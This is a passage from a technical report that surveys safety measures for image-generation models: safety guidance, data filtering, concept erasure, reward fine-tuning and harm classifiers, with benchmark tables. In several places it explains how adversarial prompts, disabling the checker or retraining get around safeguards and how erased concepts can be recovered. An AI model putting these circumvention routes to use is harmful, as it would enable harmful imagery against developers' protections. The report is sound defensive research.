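| None | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.0 | 31.4 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.5 | 29.3 |
| with safe denoiser | 35.4% | 52.6% | 48.1% | 36.6 | 29.1 |
| with Safety-Guided Flow | 22.8% | 35.3% | 29.7% | 36.8 | 28.1 |
| with Decoupled Safety Control | 8.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 32.7 | 28.7 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.3 | 31.0 |
| with safe denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% | 22.6 | 30.7 |
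| with Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| with Decoupled Safety Control | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% | 21.0 | 30.4 |

The MMA-Diffusion column is the most informative because it covers 1,000 prompts. Ring-A-Bell has only 79, so the difference between 5.1% and 2.5% is two images. With SAFREE, Decoupled Safety Control cut the MMA-Diffusion rate from 60.1% to 16.7% and added about 0.16 seconds per image. Replacing any one of its five stages with SAFREE's default behaviour raised the rate to between 39% and 49%.

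It also helped with other kinds of harm. On CoPro, a set of prompts in seven categories, the average probability that an image was inappropriate, according to Q16, was 0.223 without a safeguard, 0.153 with SAFREE alone and 0.088 with both.

Every safeguard in the table lowered the CLIP score, so the pictures matched their prompts less closely. The FID improved in some rows, but the pictures did not necessarily look better. The safe denoiser's designers suggest that their method improves FID by making pictures more varied, and they warn that small gains may not be visible.

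The rates depend heavily on the test procedure. On Ring-A-Bell, SAFREE's rate is 11.4% in its own paper and 27.8% here. The prompt sets are also older than the newest safeguards. An attacker who knew how Decoupled Safety Control worked could write new prompts against it, and its designers acknowledge that people may find ways around it.

### Who runs the safeguard

A hosted provider can apply safety guidance to every request, but anyone running an open-weight model can leave it out. Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker, which withholds finished pictures that it classifies as inappropriate, is similarly optional. When Schramowski and colleagues entered prompts that trigger the checker into Lexica, a public image-generation website, the site produced the pictures, apparently without restriction. Their own method works only because the model has already learned what harmful content looks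 like, and they acknowledge that someone could reverse it. For a safeguard to stay with a model that people can download, it has to change the weights.

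## What protection can be built into the model or placed around it?

Developers can make harmful images rarer by filtering the training data, editing the weights or training the finished model further. They can also check prompts and generated images, and limit who controls the sampler. These measures affect steering differently, because steering starts from what the base model produces.

Exact tilting multiplies the base model's odds of producing a harmful category, so changing the model to lower the category's starting probability, $\pi$, also lowers its probability under a given reward. In the earlier example, a reward of 7 raised harmful content from one image in a thousand to 52% of the output. If the developer first cuts that content to one image in a million, the same reward raises it to only about 0.1%. A reward of 14 would still raise it to 55%, however, and only a starting probability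 of zero would protect against every reward.

An output check discards some of the model's images without changing the model's probabilities. If the check misses one harmful image in ten and passes every harmless one, it divides the odds that a delivered image is harmful by ten. When the misses are random, this has the same effect as adding a cost of 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, to each harmful image. If half of a steered model's images were harmful, about 9% of the images that passed the check would still be harmful.

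### Filtering the training data

The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed explicit images from its training data. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) compared this model with version 1.4 on the 4,703 I2P prompts. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from the older model and 417 from the newer one. But the two models differ in more than their training data, and few people could repeat the experiment with only the filter changed, because training the newer model took 150,000 GPU-hours.

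In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled version with a smaller model. They trained it separately on several sets of mostly AI-generated images. The sets differed in size and in the share of images a classifier had flagged as unsafe. The classifier's nine categories included nudity, violence, weapons and disasters. Each trained model then generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content.

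| Training set | Unsafe images in the set | Unsafe images generated |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6 million images | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million images | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 8.2 million images | 5% | 25.5% |
| 7.9 million images | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 7.9 million images | None, according to one classifier | 16.6% |
| 6.7 million images | None, according to four classifiers | 13.6% |
| 1.5 million real web images | None, according to one classifier | 23.1% |

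The 1-million-image set and the 7.9-million-image set that was 1.2% unsafe contained the same 96,000 unsafe images, but the model trained on the smaller set was less safe. With equal training time, the proportion of unsafe images therefore mattered more than their number. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality. Ordinary prompts led to unsafe images about 1% of the time, whatever the training data.

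Unsafe images persisted even after the strictest filtering. Friedrich and colleagues think the model assembles them from parts that are safe on their own. In *Position*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this kind of combination with harmless features. They trained models on pictures of blond people and pictures of people in glasses, with no picture showing both, and the models could still draw blond people in glasses. So a model can still draw something after a filter has removed every example of it.

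The text encoder, the part of the model that reads the prompt, also matters. When Friedrich and colleagues replaced the usual one with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to weaken unsafe meanings, the filtered model's rate fell from 16.6% to 9.6%.

Later training can undo much of the benefit. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered model on a small set of attractive pictures that four classifiers had all labelled safe, and its rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suggest that the model simply became better at making realistic pictures of every kind. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) studied the removal of children's pictures from training data. They concluded that current filters offer limited protection for closed-weight models and none for open-weight models.

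### Erasing a concept by fine-tuning

Concept erasure edits a finished model, which costs far less than retraining it. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method that Gandikota and colleagues introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, needs only the name of the concept $c$ and no pictures. It aims at the distribution

$$p_{\text{new}}(x)\propto\frac{p(x)}{p(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. This is a tilted distribution with cost $\log p(c\mid x)$ and weight $\eta$. Safety guidance applies such a tilt each time the sampler runs, while ESD trains it into the weights:

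1. The program makes two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other.
2. The copy in training partly generates an image from a prompt that names the concept.
3. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that half-finished image twice, once with the concept's name ($\epsilon_c$) and once with a blank prompt ($\epsilon_\varnothing$).
4. The program combines the two predictions into a target, $\epsilon_\varnothing-\eta\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing)$, which points away from the concept.
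5. It adjusts the copy in training so that its own prediction, given the concept's name, moves closer to the target.

After the researchers repeated this for 1,000 updates, a prompt that named the concept steered the model away from it, with no change to the sampler.

The formula also changes pictures that have little to do with the concept. With $\eta=1$, the probability of an image that has a 1% chance of showing the concept rises tenfold relative to that of an image with a 10% chance, although neither is likely to show it. An ideal safeguard, which multiplies each probability by $1-p(c\mid x)$, would favour the 1% image by a factor of only 1.1. The loss also trains the model only on prompts that name the concept, so nothing guarantees that the formula holds for other prompts.

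How far the effect spreads depends on which weights the program changes. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, which link the words of the prompt to regions of the picture. It suits erasing artists' styles, since a user normally has to name the artist to get the style. ESD-u changes the other layers and suits erasing nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. When the researchers used ESD-u to erase Van Gogh's style, other artists' styles also lost some of their features.

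### Editing the weights with a formula

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method, UCE, that needs no training. It changes only the matrices that carry the prompt into the cross-attention layers. Each matrix, $W$, multiplies a word's numerical code, $c_i$, to produce the signal that the rest of the network uses to draw what the word describes. To erase a word, UCE changes $W$ so that the word's code produces the signal for something else.

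1. The developer lists the concepts to erase and chooses a replacement for each, such as "art" for an artist's name or a blank prompt for nudity.
2. The program computes the signal $v_i^*$ that the old matrix gives for each replacement.
3. The developer lists other concepts, with codes $c_j$, whose signals should stay the same.
4. The program finds the new matrix that minimises

$$\sum_{i}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{j}\lVert Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

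The first sum covers the erased concepts and the second the preserved ones. Because every term is the square of a linear expression, the answer has an exact formula:

$$W=\Big(\sum_i v_i^*c_i^\top+\sum_j W_{\text{old}}\,c_jc_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_ic_i^\top+\sum_j c_jc_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

The whole edit takes less than a minute.

A one-number example shows why the two goals can conflict. Suppose the old matrix is the number 1, an erased concept has the code 1 and a target signal of 0, and a preserved concept has the code 2 and should keep its signal of 2. The formula gives $W=4/5$, so both concepts keep 80% of their signal. Real codes contain hundreds of numbers, so a matrix can usually separate unrelated concepts much better than this, but the conflict returns when concepts are similar or numerous. In a test with 1,000 artists, Gandikota and colleagues could erase 100 and keep the image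 quality close to the original, with an FID of 15.1 against 14.5. Erasing 500 raised the FID to 72.4.

UCE makes the model respond to an erased name as if the user had typed the replacement. It leaves the layers that turn signals into pictures unchanged, so the model's overall distribution of images may change very little. A cost computed on the picture rather than on the prompt could therefore still favour the erased content.

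Whether the edit works also depends on the model's design. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE works on any model with linear cross-attention matrices. Newer models such as FLUX.1 process words and image patches together in shared attention layers. In *SafeRoPE*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that methods built for the older design don't carry over. Their method changes only the attention components that respond most strongly to unsafe prompts. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure in newer, flow-matching models as a problem of maximising a reward.

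### Avoiding a concept or removing it

Gandikota and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody could circumvent ESD, even with access to the weights. Later tests contradict this. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between avoiding a concept and removing it. A model that avoids golf balls draws something else when a user asks for one, but it may still be able to draw them. Removal makes pictures of golf balls improbable however the model arrives at them. In terms of tilting, avoidance changes the distribution for certain prompts, while removal lowers $\pi$ itself.

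The researchers tested seven methods of erasing concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten everyday objects and three art styles. With every method, prompts that named the erased concept produced it in at most 4.4% of images. They then ran harder tests to find out whether the model could still draw the concept. In the most revealing test, it returned in about two-thirds or more of the images after the lightest edits, UCE and ESD-x, but in fewer than one in ten after the most thorough methods.

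Removing a concept thoroughly made the model worse at drawing other things. After the two most thorough methods, a classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only 52% to 53% of images, compared with 71% to 75% after UCE and ESD-x. One of the two, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make pictures of the concept less probable. The same weights help to draw many different things, so a change large enough to remove one concept is likely to affect others.

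Lu and colleagues caution that the division is not absolute. Some methods did well in one kind of test and failed in another, so a developer who runs a single test may overestimate how much an edit has removed. The study also left out abstract ideas such as violence.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (November 2026), Shi, Wei and colleagues audited the network's internal activity. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break this activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, to test whether an edited model still responds to features of the concept taken from the original model. The concept returned in 40 of 67 combinations of concept and erasure method. It returned much more often for objects and nudity (26 of 28) than for art styles and copyrighted characters or logos (14 of 39).

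The total of 40 probably overstates the effect, because it counts a success under either of two set-ups judged on the same test images. Individually, the set-ups succeeded in 22 and 37 cases. In a fresh test on pictures of cats, with the procedure fixed in advance, the erased animal returned in 7 of 48 images, below the researchers' threshold for recovery. A pilot on FLUX.1 succeeded in 11 of 48 cases, barely more than the 8 of 48 for a random control. The audit also can't show how much the edited model retains, because the features it supplies contain information from the original.

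Even complete erasure might not last once people download the model and train it further. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) observes that most research on erasure pays this problem little attention, and Kale and colleagues describe safety fine-tuning of open models as easily reversed. Some researchers are trying to build models that stop working if trained on a forbidden subject. These methods often need examples of the subject, which rules out most work on child abuse imagery because developers generally cannot legally possess it.

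### Training toward safety with a reward

Reward fine-tuning can improve safety as well as beauty. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) starts from a reward that measures how well an image matches its prompt. That reward alone would teach the model to satisfy harmful requests, so the researchers change the text the image has to match.

Their program first averages the numerical codes of some safe descriptions, subtracts the average for unsafe ones and scales the result to length 1. This gives a safety direction, $v$. If the code of a prompt, $z$, points away from the safety direction, the program treats the prompt as unsafe and replaces its code with

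$$z'=\frac{z+\alpha v}{\lVert z+\alpha v\rVert},\qquad \alpha=0.5$$

The reward is then the similarity between the image and $z'$. For example, a prompt whose similarity to the safety direction is −0.2 moves to +0.29, and the new code still has a similarity of 0.88 to the original request. The reward therefore favors a safer version of roughly the same picture. However, a prompt that starts below −0.5 stays on the unsafe side even after the shift.

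The program trains the model with a policy-gradient method that compares each image's reward with the average for a group of images from the same prompt. An image only has to score above that average, so the method can learn from a prompt even when the model's first attempts are all bad.

The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on roughly 1,900 prompts about nudity and 7,100 ordinary ones. On I2P, the share of images that the classifier Q16 flagged as inappropriate fell from 48.9% to 18.1%. The share also fell for violence and self-harm, which the unsafe training prompts did not target. A nudity detector found 31 exposed body parts, down from 646 before training, compared with 121 for ESD-u and 182 for UCE.

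The paper's abstract gives a lower count of 15, but no single version of the model achieved both headline results. The version with the count of 15 produced inappropriate images 33.4% of the time.

The main version also became better at following complicated prompts, with its GenEval score rising from 42.1% to 47.8%. Part of the gain probably came from the ordinary training prompts, which resembled those in the benchmark. Training on nudity prompts alone gave a score of 44.1%. The FID on everyday prompts worsened from 37.4 to 52.3. Kumar and colleagues attribute this mainly to training on the model's own pictures.

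A simpler reward that only penalised matches with unsafe prompts did much more damage. In a separate comparison, its FID was 167.5, against 98.5 for the safety direction and 90.9 for the original model. Training the model towards acceptable images seems to work better than only penalising unsafe ones. But the reward relies on HPS, which favoured White and attractive faces in other studies, so training for safety this way could also change who appears in the pictures.

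### Checking prompts and pictures

In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) describe prompt filters and checks on finished images as widely deployed but passive, because they can only block a request or reject a result. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) says that many filters concentrate on sexual content and cover violence and gore poorly. Han and Lee instead leave the image model unchanged and train a small controller that uses the half-finished image to set how strongly it intervenes.

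Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, combine both kinds of check and try to give the user a usable picture instead of a refusal. They begin with a theorem about what any safeguard must change. Let $u$ be the average unsafety of the images for a prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

$$u_{\text{after}}\ge u_{\text{before}}-\mathrm{TV}$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions before and after the intervention. If half of the images for a prompt are unsafe, reducing the share to 4% requires a distance of at least 0.46. A prompt that already gives safe images requires no change at all. This is an argument for intervening only on risky prompts, whereas editing the weights can affect everybody's pictures.

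SPOT works as follows:

1. A language model estimates how risky the prompt is and suggests rewrites.
2. The program picks the version with the best balance between low risk and closeness to the original wording. If the prompt is already safe enough, it normally stays as it is.
3. The unchanged image model generates a picture from the chosen prompt.
4. A vision-language model, which can judge images as well as text, scores the picture. If the estimated risk is below a set threshold, the user receives it.
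5. Otherwise, the program starts again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

The rewrite makes the model sample from the distribution for a safer prompt instead of the risky one, and the image check then discards some of the resulting images. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SPOT reduced the share of inappropriate images generated from I2P prompts from 36% to 6%, compared with 25% for ESD-u and 30% for UCE. On CoProV2, another set of unsafe prompts, the share fell from 51% to 4%, and four existing kinds of adversarial prompt raised it to at most 6%. SPOT left 97.7% of harmless prompts unchanged, and image quality on those prompts was almost identical to the original model's.

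For 3.6% of prompts, every attempt fails the check, and the procedure still gives the user the last picture. These pictures may account for much of the harmful content that remains. A provider could withhold them, which would mean occasionally refusing a request. The result would still depend on the vision-language model's judgment, and the researchers recommend using SPOT alongside other protections.

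### What developers use now

Developers usually disclose their safeguards only in general terms, according to a 2026 review of industry practice by Kale and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn. The review focuses on child abuse imagery, but many of the same measures apply to other harmful content.

| Stage | What developers and platforms do | Main weakness |
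|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Avoid known bad websites; match images against fingerprints of known abuse material; run classifiers; sometimes remove adult content | Detection misses some images, and models can combine harmless concepts |
| Testing before release | Search for prompts that produce harmful images and fix what they find | US law forbids generating abuse imagery even as a test, so developers use substitutes or skip the test |
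| Running a hosted model | Classify prompts and finished images; let users report violations | Disguised prompts can get past the classifiers |
| Publishing an open-weight model | Include a safety classifier or fine-tune the model for safety | Users can switch off the classifier or retrain the model |
| Hosting other people's models | Remove reported models; block files that match known abusive ones | Exact matching misses a slightly altered copy, and enforcement varies |

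According to the review, most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-weight models, and most of the models people have adapted to make it are based on open-weight models.

Newer open-weight models are not reliably safer. Friedrich and colleagues gave the same mostly adversarial prompts to 17 of them, released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that the share of unsafe images rose by about 6 percentage points a year. They caution that the cause may be greater realism rather than weaker safeguards. Some developers aim only to prevent illegal content, so a model can meet its developer's policy and still do badly on a test that counts images of weapons or gore as unsafe.

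Limiting access can protect a model without changing what it can generate. Friedrich and colleagues allow the models from their experiments to be downloaded only for research use. A hosted service that accepts only prompts restricts users more, because they cannot choose the sampler's reward or its weight.

The industry review does not establish whether any hosted service lets customers attach their own cost. To offer this, a provider would have to run the customer's scoring program inside its sampler or send out intermediate images for scoring. The provider could still check every finished image before releasing it, but a customer could steer the model to produce more harmful images, and a check with the same miss rate would then let many more of them through.

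## Where do safeguards fail because harm is badly specified?

Every safeguard needs a working definition of harm, but a broader definition can protect less well than a narrower one. Safe Latent Diffusion covers seven categories of harm, from hate to illegal activity, with one list of 20 terms. In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that the full list can protect much less well than the few terms that fit the prompt.

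### Steering away from the wrong harm

The researchers took 500 prompts for sexual images and 500 for violent ones from an existing benchmark. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the prompts without a safeguard, then with Safe Latent Diffusion using different parts of its list. They used NudeNet to classify the images from the sexual prompts and Q16 to classify those from the violent ones.

| Terms the safeguard steered away from | Harmful images, sexual prompts | Harmful images, violence prompts |
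|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

On the sexual prompts, the terms for sexual content removed nearly all the nudity, but the full list, which includes those terms, left nudity in almost half of the images. On the violence prompts, even mismatched terms helped, but the full list left more than twice as many harmful images as the terms for violence alone.

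Steering away from hate raised the rate on sexual prompts by 26 images out of 500, a difference that chance could produce. The researchers repeated the experiment with other word lists, with SAFREE and with a newer model. These are the results for sexual prompts:

| Set-up | No safeguard | Hate only | Sexual content only | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 20 terms | 67.2% | 72.4% | 3.2% | 48.8% |
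| Seven category names | 67.2% | 72.7% | 12.2% | 42.9% |
| 42 detailed terms | 67.2% | 67.4% | 2.8% | 25.8% |
| SAFREE | 67.2% | 72.6% | 32.6% | 63.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 51.0% | 50.2% | 7.8% | 18.2% |

In all five set-ups, the full list did much worse than the matching terms. The evidence that steering away from hate increases nudity is weaker, because the increase appears in three set-ups that share one baseline and nearly disappears in the other two.

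### Why the directions conflict

Safe Latent Diffusion pushes the image in a different direction depending on which harm category's terms it uses. When Xiang and colleagues plotted these safety directions in three dimensions, some overlapped and others pointed in nearly opposite directions. The angles between them also changed during sampling.

Suppose the directions away from two harms are arrows of length 1, set 120 degrees apart. Their average is an arrow of length 0.5 that lies 60 degrees from each. Following the average moves the image away from each harm at only $0.5\times\cos 60^\circ = 0.25$ times the speed of following that harm's own arrow. If the program follows just one arrow, the push along the other is $\cos 120^\circ=-0.5$, so the image moves away from the first harm and, half as fast, toward the second.

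This picture is simplified, because Safe Latent Diffusion gives the network all the terms as one prompt and doesn't average separate arrows. The researchers measured how much of each category's direction survives in the combined direction in the actual method. On sexual prompts, the sexual direction survived poorly. Their measure equals the cosine of the angle between the category's direction and the combined one, so it ignores any loss of length. In the example it would be 0.5, although the push has fallen to 0.25.

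The ideal correction described earlier would largely avoid the problem. If no picture belongs to two harmful categories, the total probability of harm, $\pi$, is the sum of the probabilities $\pi_i$ for each category, and the correction becomes

$$\nabla\log(1-\pi)=-\sum_i\frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi}\,\nabla\log\pi_i$$

Unlike a fixed word list, this method weights each direction by how likely that harm is. If an image has a 60% chance of becoming sexual and a 1% chance of becoming hateful, the sexual direction gets 60 times the weight, so a conflict between the two directions hardly matters.

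### Choosing one category at a time

Xiang and colleagues' remedy, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance, approximates this weighting by giving one category all the weight. At each sampling step, the program does the following:

1. It predicts the noise with the user's prompt, with a blank prompt and with each category's terms.
2. It subtracts the blank prediction from the others, which gives a direction $g_p$ for the prompt and a direction $g_i$ for each category.
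3. It computes the cosine of the angle between $g_p$ and each $g_i$, and picks the category with the highest value.
4. It applies Safe Latent Diffusion's usual correction with only that category's terms.

The SAFREE version instead removes each category's harmful subspace separately from the prompt's numerical code and picks the category whose removal leaves the smallest remainder. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues had similarly found that their CLIP-based safeguard worked better when it corrected for the single most likely concept than when it averaged several.

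The researchers tested the remedy on four sets of prompts and counted an image as harmful if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it.

| Prompt set | No safeguard | Safe Latent Diffusion | with one category | SAFREE | with one category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 42.2% | 12.7% | 10.2% | 20.0% | 18.9% |
| T2VSafetyBench | 58.3% | 25.2% | 9.8% | 41.5% | 37.5% |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 52.3% | 15.7% | 9.8% | 24.2% | 17.5% |
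| CoProV2 | 28.2% | 7.1% | 3.9% | 14.2% | 11.8% |

With Safe Latent Diffusion, image quality on ordinary prompts hardly changed. Most of the largest gain, 15.4 percentage points on T2VSafetyBench, may reflect a poor choice of words in the original list. Replacing those words with synonyms lowered the rate for ordinary Safe Latent Diffusion from 25.2% to 14.8%, about two-thirds of that gain, and the remedy then lowered it only to 10.6%.

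The researchers also tried having GPT-4o choose the category once, from the prompt. This lowered the rate on T2VSafetyBench to 12.3%, but the rate on the Unsafe Diffusion prompts was 20.1%, worse than with the full list. They attribute the worse result to ambiguous prompts and to the choice staying fixed during sampling. Their own method adapts at each step but takes 10.3 seconds per image with seven categories, compared with 4.0 for the original safeguard.

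The remedy can steer away from only one harm per step, although harms often occur together. In the human-labelled images from *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, 16.8% of the pictures made from sexual prompts also contained violence. The program may switch categories between steps, but it does not correct a harm that is never the closest match to the prompt. A harm outside the seven categories has no direction of its own, so the program uses the nearest listed category. On I2P, the remedy cut the rate of sexual content by 61% relative to ordinary Safe Latent Diffusion, but the rate of harassment by only 1%.

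### When a reward outbids a penalty

Even a safeguard that targets the right harm can lose to a stronger incentive. If a user adds a reward $r$ and the provider adds a safety penalty $c$, the tilted distribution is

$$p^*(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\,r(x)-c(x)}$$

Only the difference between the reward and the penalty affects the output. In the earlier example, a reward of 7 raised a rare category from 0.1% of images to 52%. A penalty of 4 leaves a net reward of 3, which multiplies the category's odds by about 20 and gives it a share of about 2%. If the user doubles the reward to 14 with the same penalty, the share rises to 96%.

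A large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty, but a provider that controls the sampler can cap the reward. If it caps rewards at 7 and sets the penalty at 14, harmful images become about 1,100 times rarer than they were before steering.

Safeguards can contain the same kind of trade-off within themselves. SPOT, the prompt-rewriting system from Lee and colleagues, chooses the rewrite $c'$ of a prompt $c$ that minimises

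$$d(c,c')+\alpha\max\big(\hat u(c')-\tau,\,0\big)$$

where $d$ measures how far the rewrite strays from the original, $\hat u$ is its estimated risk, $\tau$ is the acceptable risk and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A risky rewrite can win if it stays close enough to the user's wording, which is one reason SPOT also checks the finished image.

A hard constraint allows no such trade, because it gives forbidden images an infinite cost that no finite reward can offset. Gadginmath and colleagues, whose barrier method enforces hard constraints, say that soft guidance methods "merely act as probabilistic incentives".

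Suppose, however, that a hard constraint relies on a classifier that misses 5% of harmful images at random. The constraint then cuts the rare category from 0.1% of images to only 0.005%, but a user's reward of 7 raises it to about 5%. That is more than the 2% that remained under the soft penalty, where the score identified every harmful image. A hard constraint with an unreliable score can therefore protect less well than a soft penalty with an accurate one.

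### How accurate are harm scores?

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* tested three moderation systems on 1,500 generated images that people had labelled. The table gives each system's recall (the share of harmful images it flagged) and precision (the share of flagged images that were harmful).

| Type of harm | ShieldGemma | OpenAI's moderation service | Amazon Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
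| Sexual content | 20% / 10% | 30% / 98% | 71% / 65% |
| Violence | 37% / 59% | 69% / 93% | 63% / 94% |
| Self-harm | 59% / 9% | 15% / 93% | 65% / 18% |
| Hate speech | 56% / 22% | 4% / 4% | 7% / 100% |
| Stereotypes | 32% / 10% | 8% / 5% | 0% / 0% |

Some of these failures come from a badly chosen threshold. OpenAI's service caught only 15% of the self-harm images, but it scored a random self-harm image higher than a random other image about 95% of the time. A lower threshold would catch many more. For stereotypes, all three systems scored a random stereotype image higher than a random other image less than 50% of the time, so no threshold would help. ShieldGemma and OpenAI's service have no specific category for stereotypes or hate speech, and the researchers had to use the highest score from any other category.

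The human labels are uncertain. All eight annotators had a Greek cultural background, and they agreed much more closely about violence than about hate speech or stereotypes. The researchers also counted mild cases as harmful, which probably lowered the recall figures.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three safety checkers with human labels on 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's safety checker agreed with the labels 59.0% of the time, a research classifier called Unsafe Diffusion 73.5%, and a system listed as Moderation API 89.2%. But the agreement rate can overstate how well a checker detects harm. If only 10% of the images were harmful, a program that passed every image would agree with the labels 90% of the time.

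Faulty classifiers also weaken the evidence that safeguards work, because many studies use Q16 and NudeNet to count harmful images. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested these and other classifiers on about 10,000 real and generated images. NudeNet, which was trained on real photographs, did worse on generated images. Artistic styles and grids of several pictures were common sources of error. The classifiers' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. A measured drop in hateful images is therefore weaker evidence that a safeguard works than a similar drop in nudity.

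### Rare harms and false alarms

When harmful images are rare, even an accurate check can block more harmless images than harmful ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are harmful, and a check blocks 95% of the harmful images and 5% of the harmless ones. It blocks 95 harmful images, misses 5, and blocks 495 harmless ones, so only about 16% of the blocked images are harmful.

The same check would look far better on a test set in which half the images are harmful. It would flag 4,750 harmful images and 250 harmless ones, a precision of 95%. A provider that relied on this figure would badly underestimate how many ordinary requests the check would block.

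The results for sexual content allow a rough comparison with real systems. About 183 of the 1,500 labelled images were sexually explicit. Given the precision and recall figures, this implies false-alarm rates of about 0.08% for OpenAI's service and 5.4% for Rekognition.

| Check, applied to 10,000 images of which 100 are harmful | Harmful images caught | Harmful images missed | Harmless images blocked |
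|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 5% false alarms | 95 | 5 | 495 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 30 | 70 | About 8 |
| Rekognition | 71 | 29 | About 530 |

The estimate for OpenAI's service is very imprecise because it rests on a single false alarm. Many of the other images in the test were violent or hateful, so false-alarm rates on ordinary pictures could differ. Even so, the two services make very different trade-offs, and both have much lower detection rates than the hypothetical check.

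### Whose images, and whose judgement?

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose half of the 9,900 harmless images show women and half show men, and the false-alarm rate is 8% for women and 2% for men. The average is still 5%, but the check blocks 396 pictures of women and 99 of men.

Audits of image filters have found gender gaps, though not always in the same direction. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) found that three common classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men, even when the women were doing everyday activities. *Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, 2026) compared older classifiers with vision-language models that explain their decisions. Two of the systems were stricter with images of men and two with images of women, and the models that gave explanations were not consistently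 fairer.

A biased harm score used as a steering cost would also change who appears in pictures, much as biased quality rewards do, and nobody would see a refusal or a blocked image.

People also disagree about what is harmful. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, asked 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to rate 1,000 generated images together with their prompts. Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a woman and a man rated the same material, the probability that the woman gave the higher harm rating was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher rating than a White rater was 0.57.

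These average differences are modest, but they can change decisions. Of the 450 bias-related items, simulated five-person panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else would probably have passed. The study deliberately included many items on which earlier reviewers had disagreed, so people would probably disagree less about ordinary images.

Rastogi and colleagues also compared ShieldGemma, another classifier called LlavaGuard and reviewers trained in safety policy. Each flagged between 24% and 34% of the items as unsafe, but only 9% were flagged by all three. Measured against the diverse raters, all three missed bias more often than sexual content.

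Some of this disagreement is about values, and more accurate detection would not resolve it. *What counts as harm* (2026), a study of AI image moderation, argues that without feminist intervention the technology defaults to norms that treat pornography as legitimate entertainment. Two people who disagree about whether pornography is legitimate entertainment could agree on everything a picture shows and still want different thresholds. Abdel Magid and colleagues similarly call "not safe for work" an ambiguous category that depends on culture.

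### Harm that the picture does not show

Some definitions of harm fail because they cover only what a picture depicts and leave out what people can do with it. For *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 669 requests for images such as a cheerful cartoon poster with dangerous medication advice, or a fabricated record that supports a false claim. On average, the 11 image generators they tested refused only 2.45% of them.

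The researchers then tested detectors on 500 of the harmful images and 200 harmless ones of similar kinds. Five specialised safety models, given only the image, detected between 1.6% and 44.0% of the harmful ones. GPT-5.4 detected 62.6% when it applied a general safety policy, and 90.8% when it followed a more specific procedure. In that procedure, it checked whether an image contained the relevant content, whether that content could do substantial harm, whether the visual design helped it do so, and whether anything visible made it harmless.

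Both procedures used the same pictures, so the improvement came from better questions. But the researchers designed those questions around their own benchmark's categories, so detection might be lower on other material. Neither procedure flagged any of the 200 harmless images, but with so few images, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1.5%. At that rate, the check would block about 150 of the 9,900 harmless images in the earlier example.

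Consent is a different problem because it can't be determined from the image. Suppose 100 intimate images look alike, but 30 of them depict real people who never consented. A cost computed only from pixels can't distinguish those 30, so the safeguard must either block all 100, including the 70 legitimate images, or allow all 100, including the 30 abusive ones. A larger classifier wouldn't help, because its input still wouldn't include whether the person consented.

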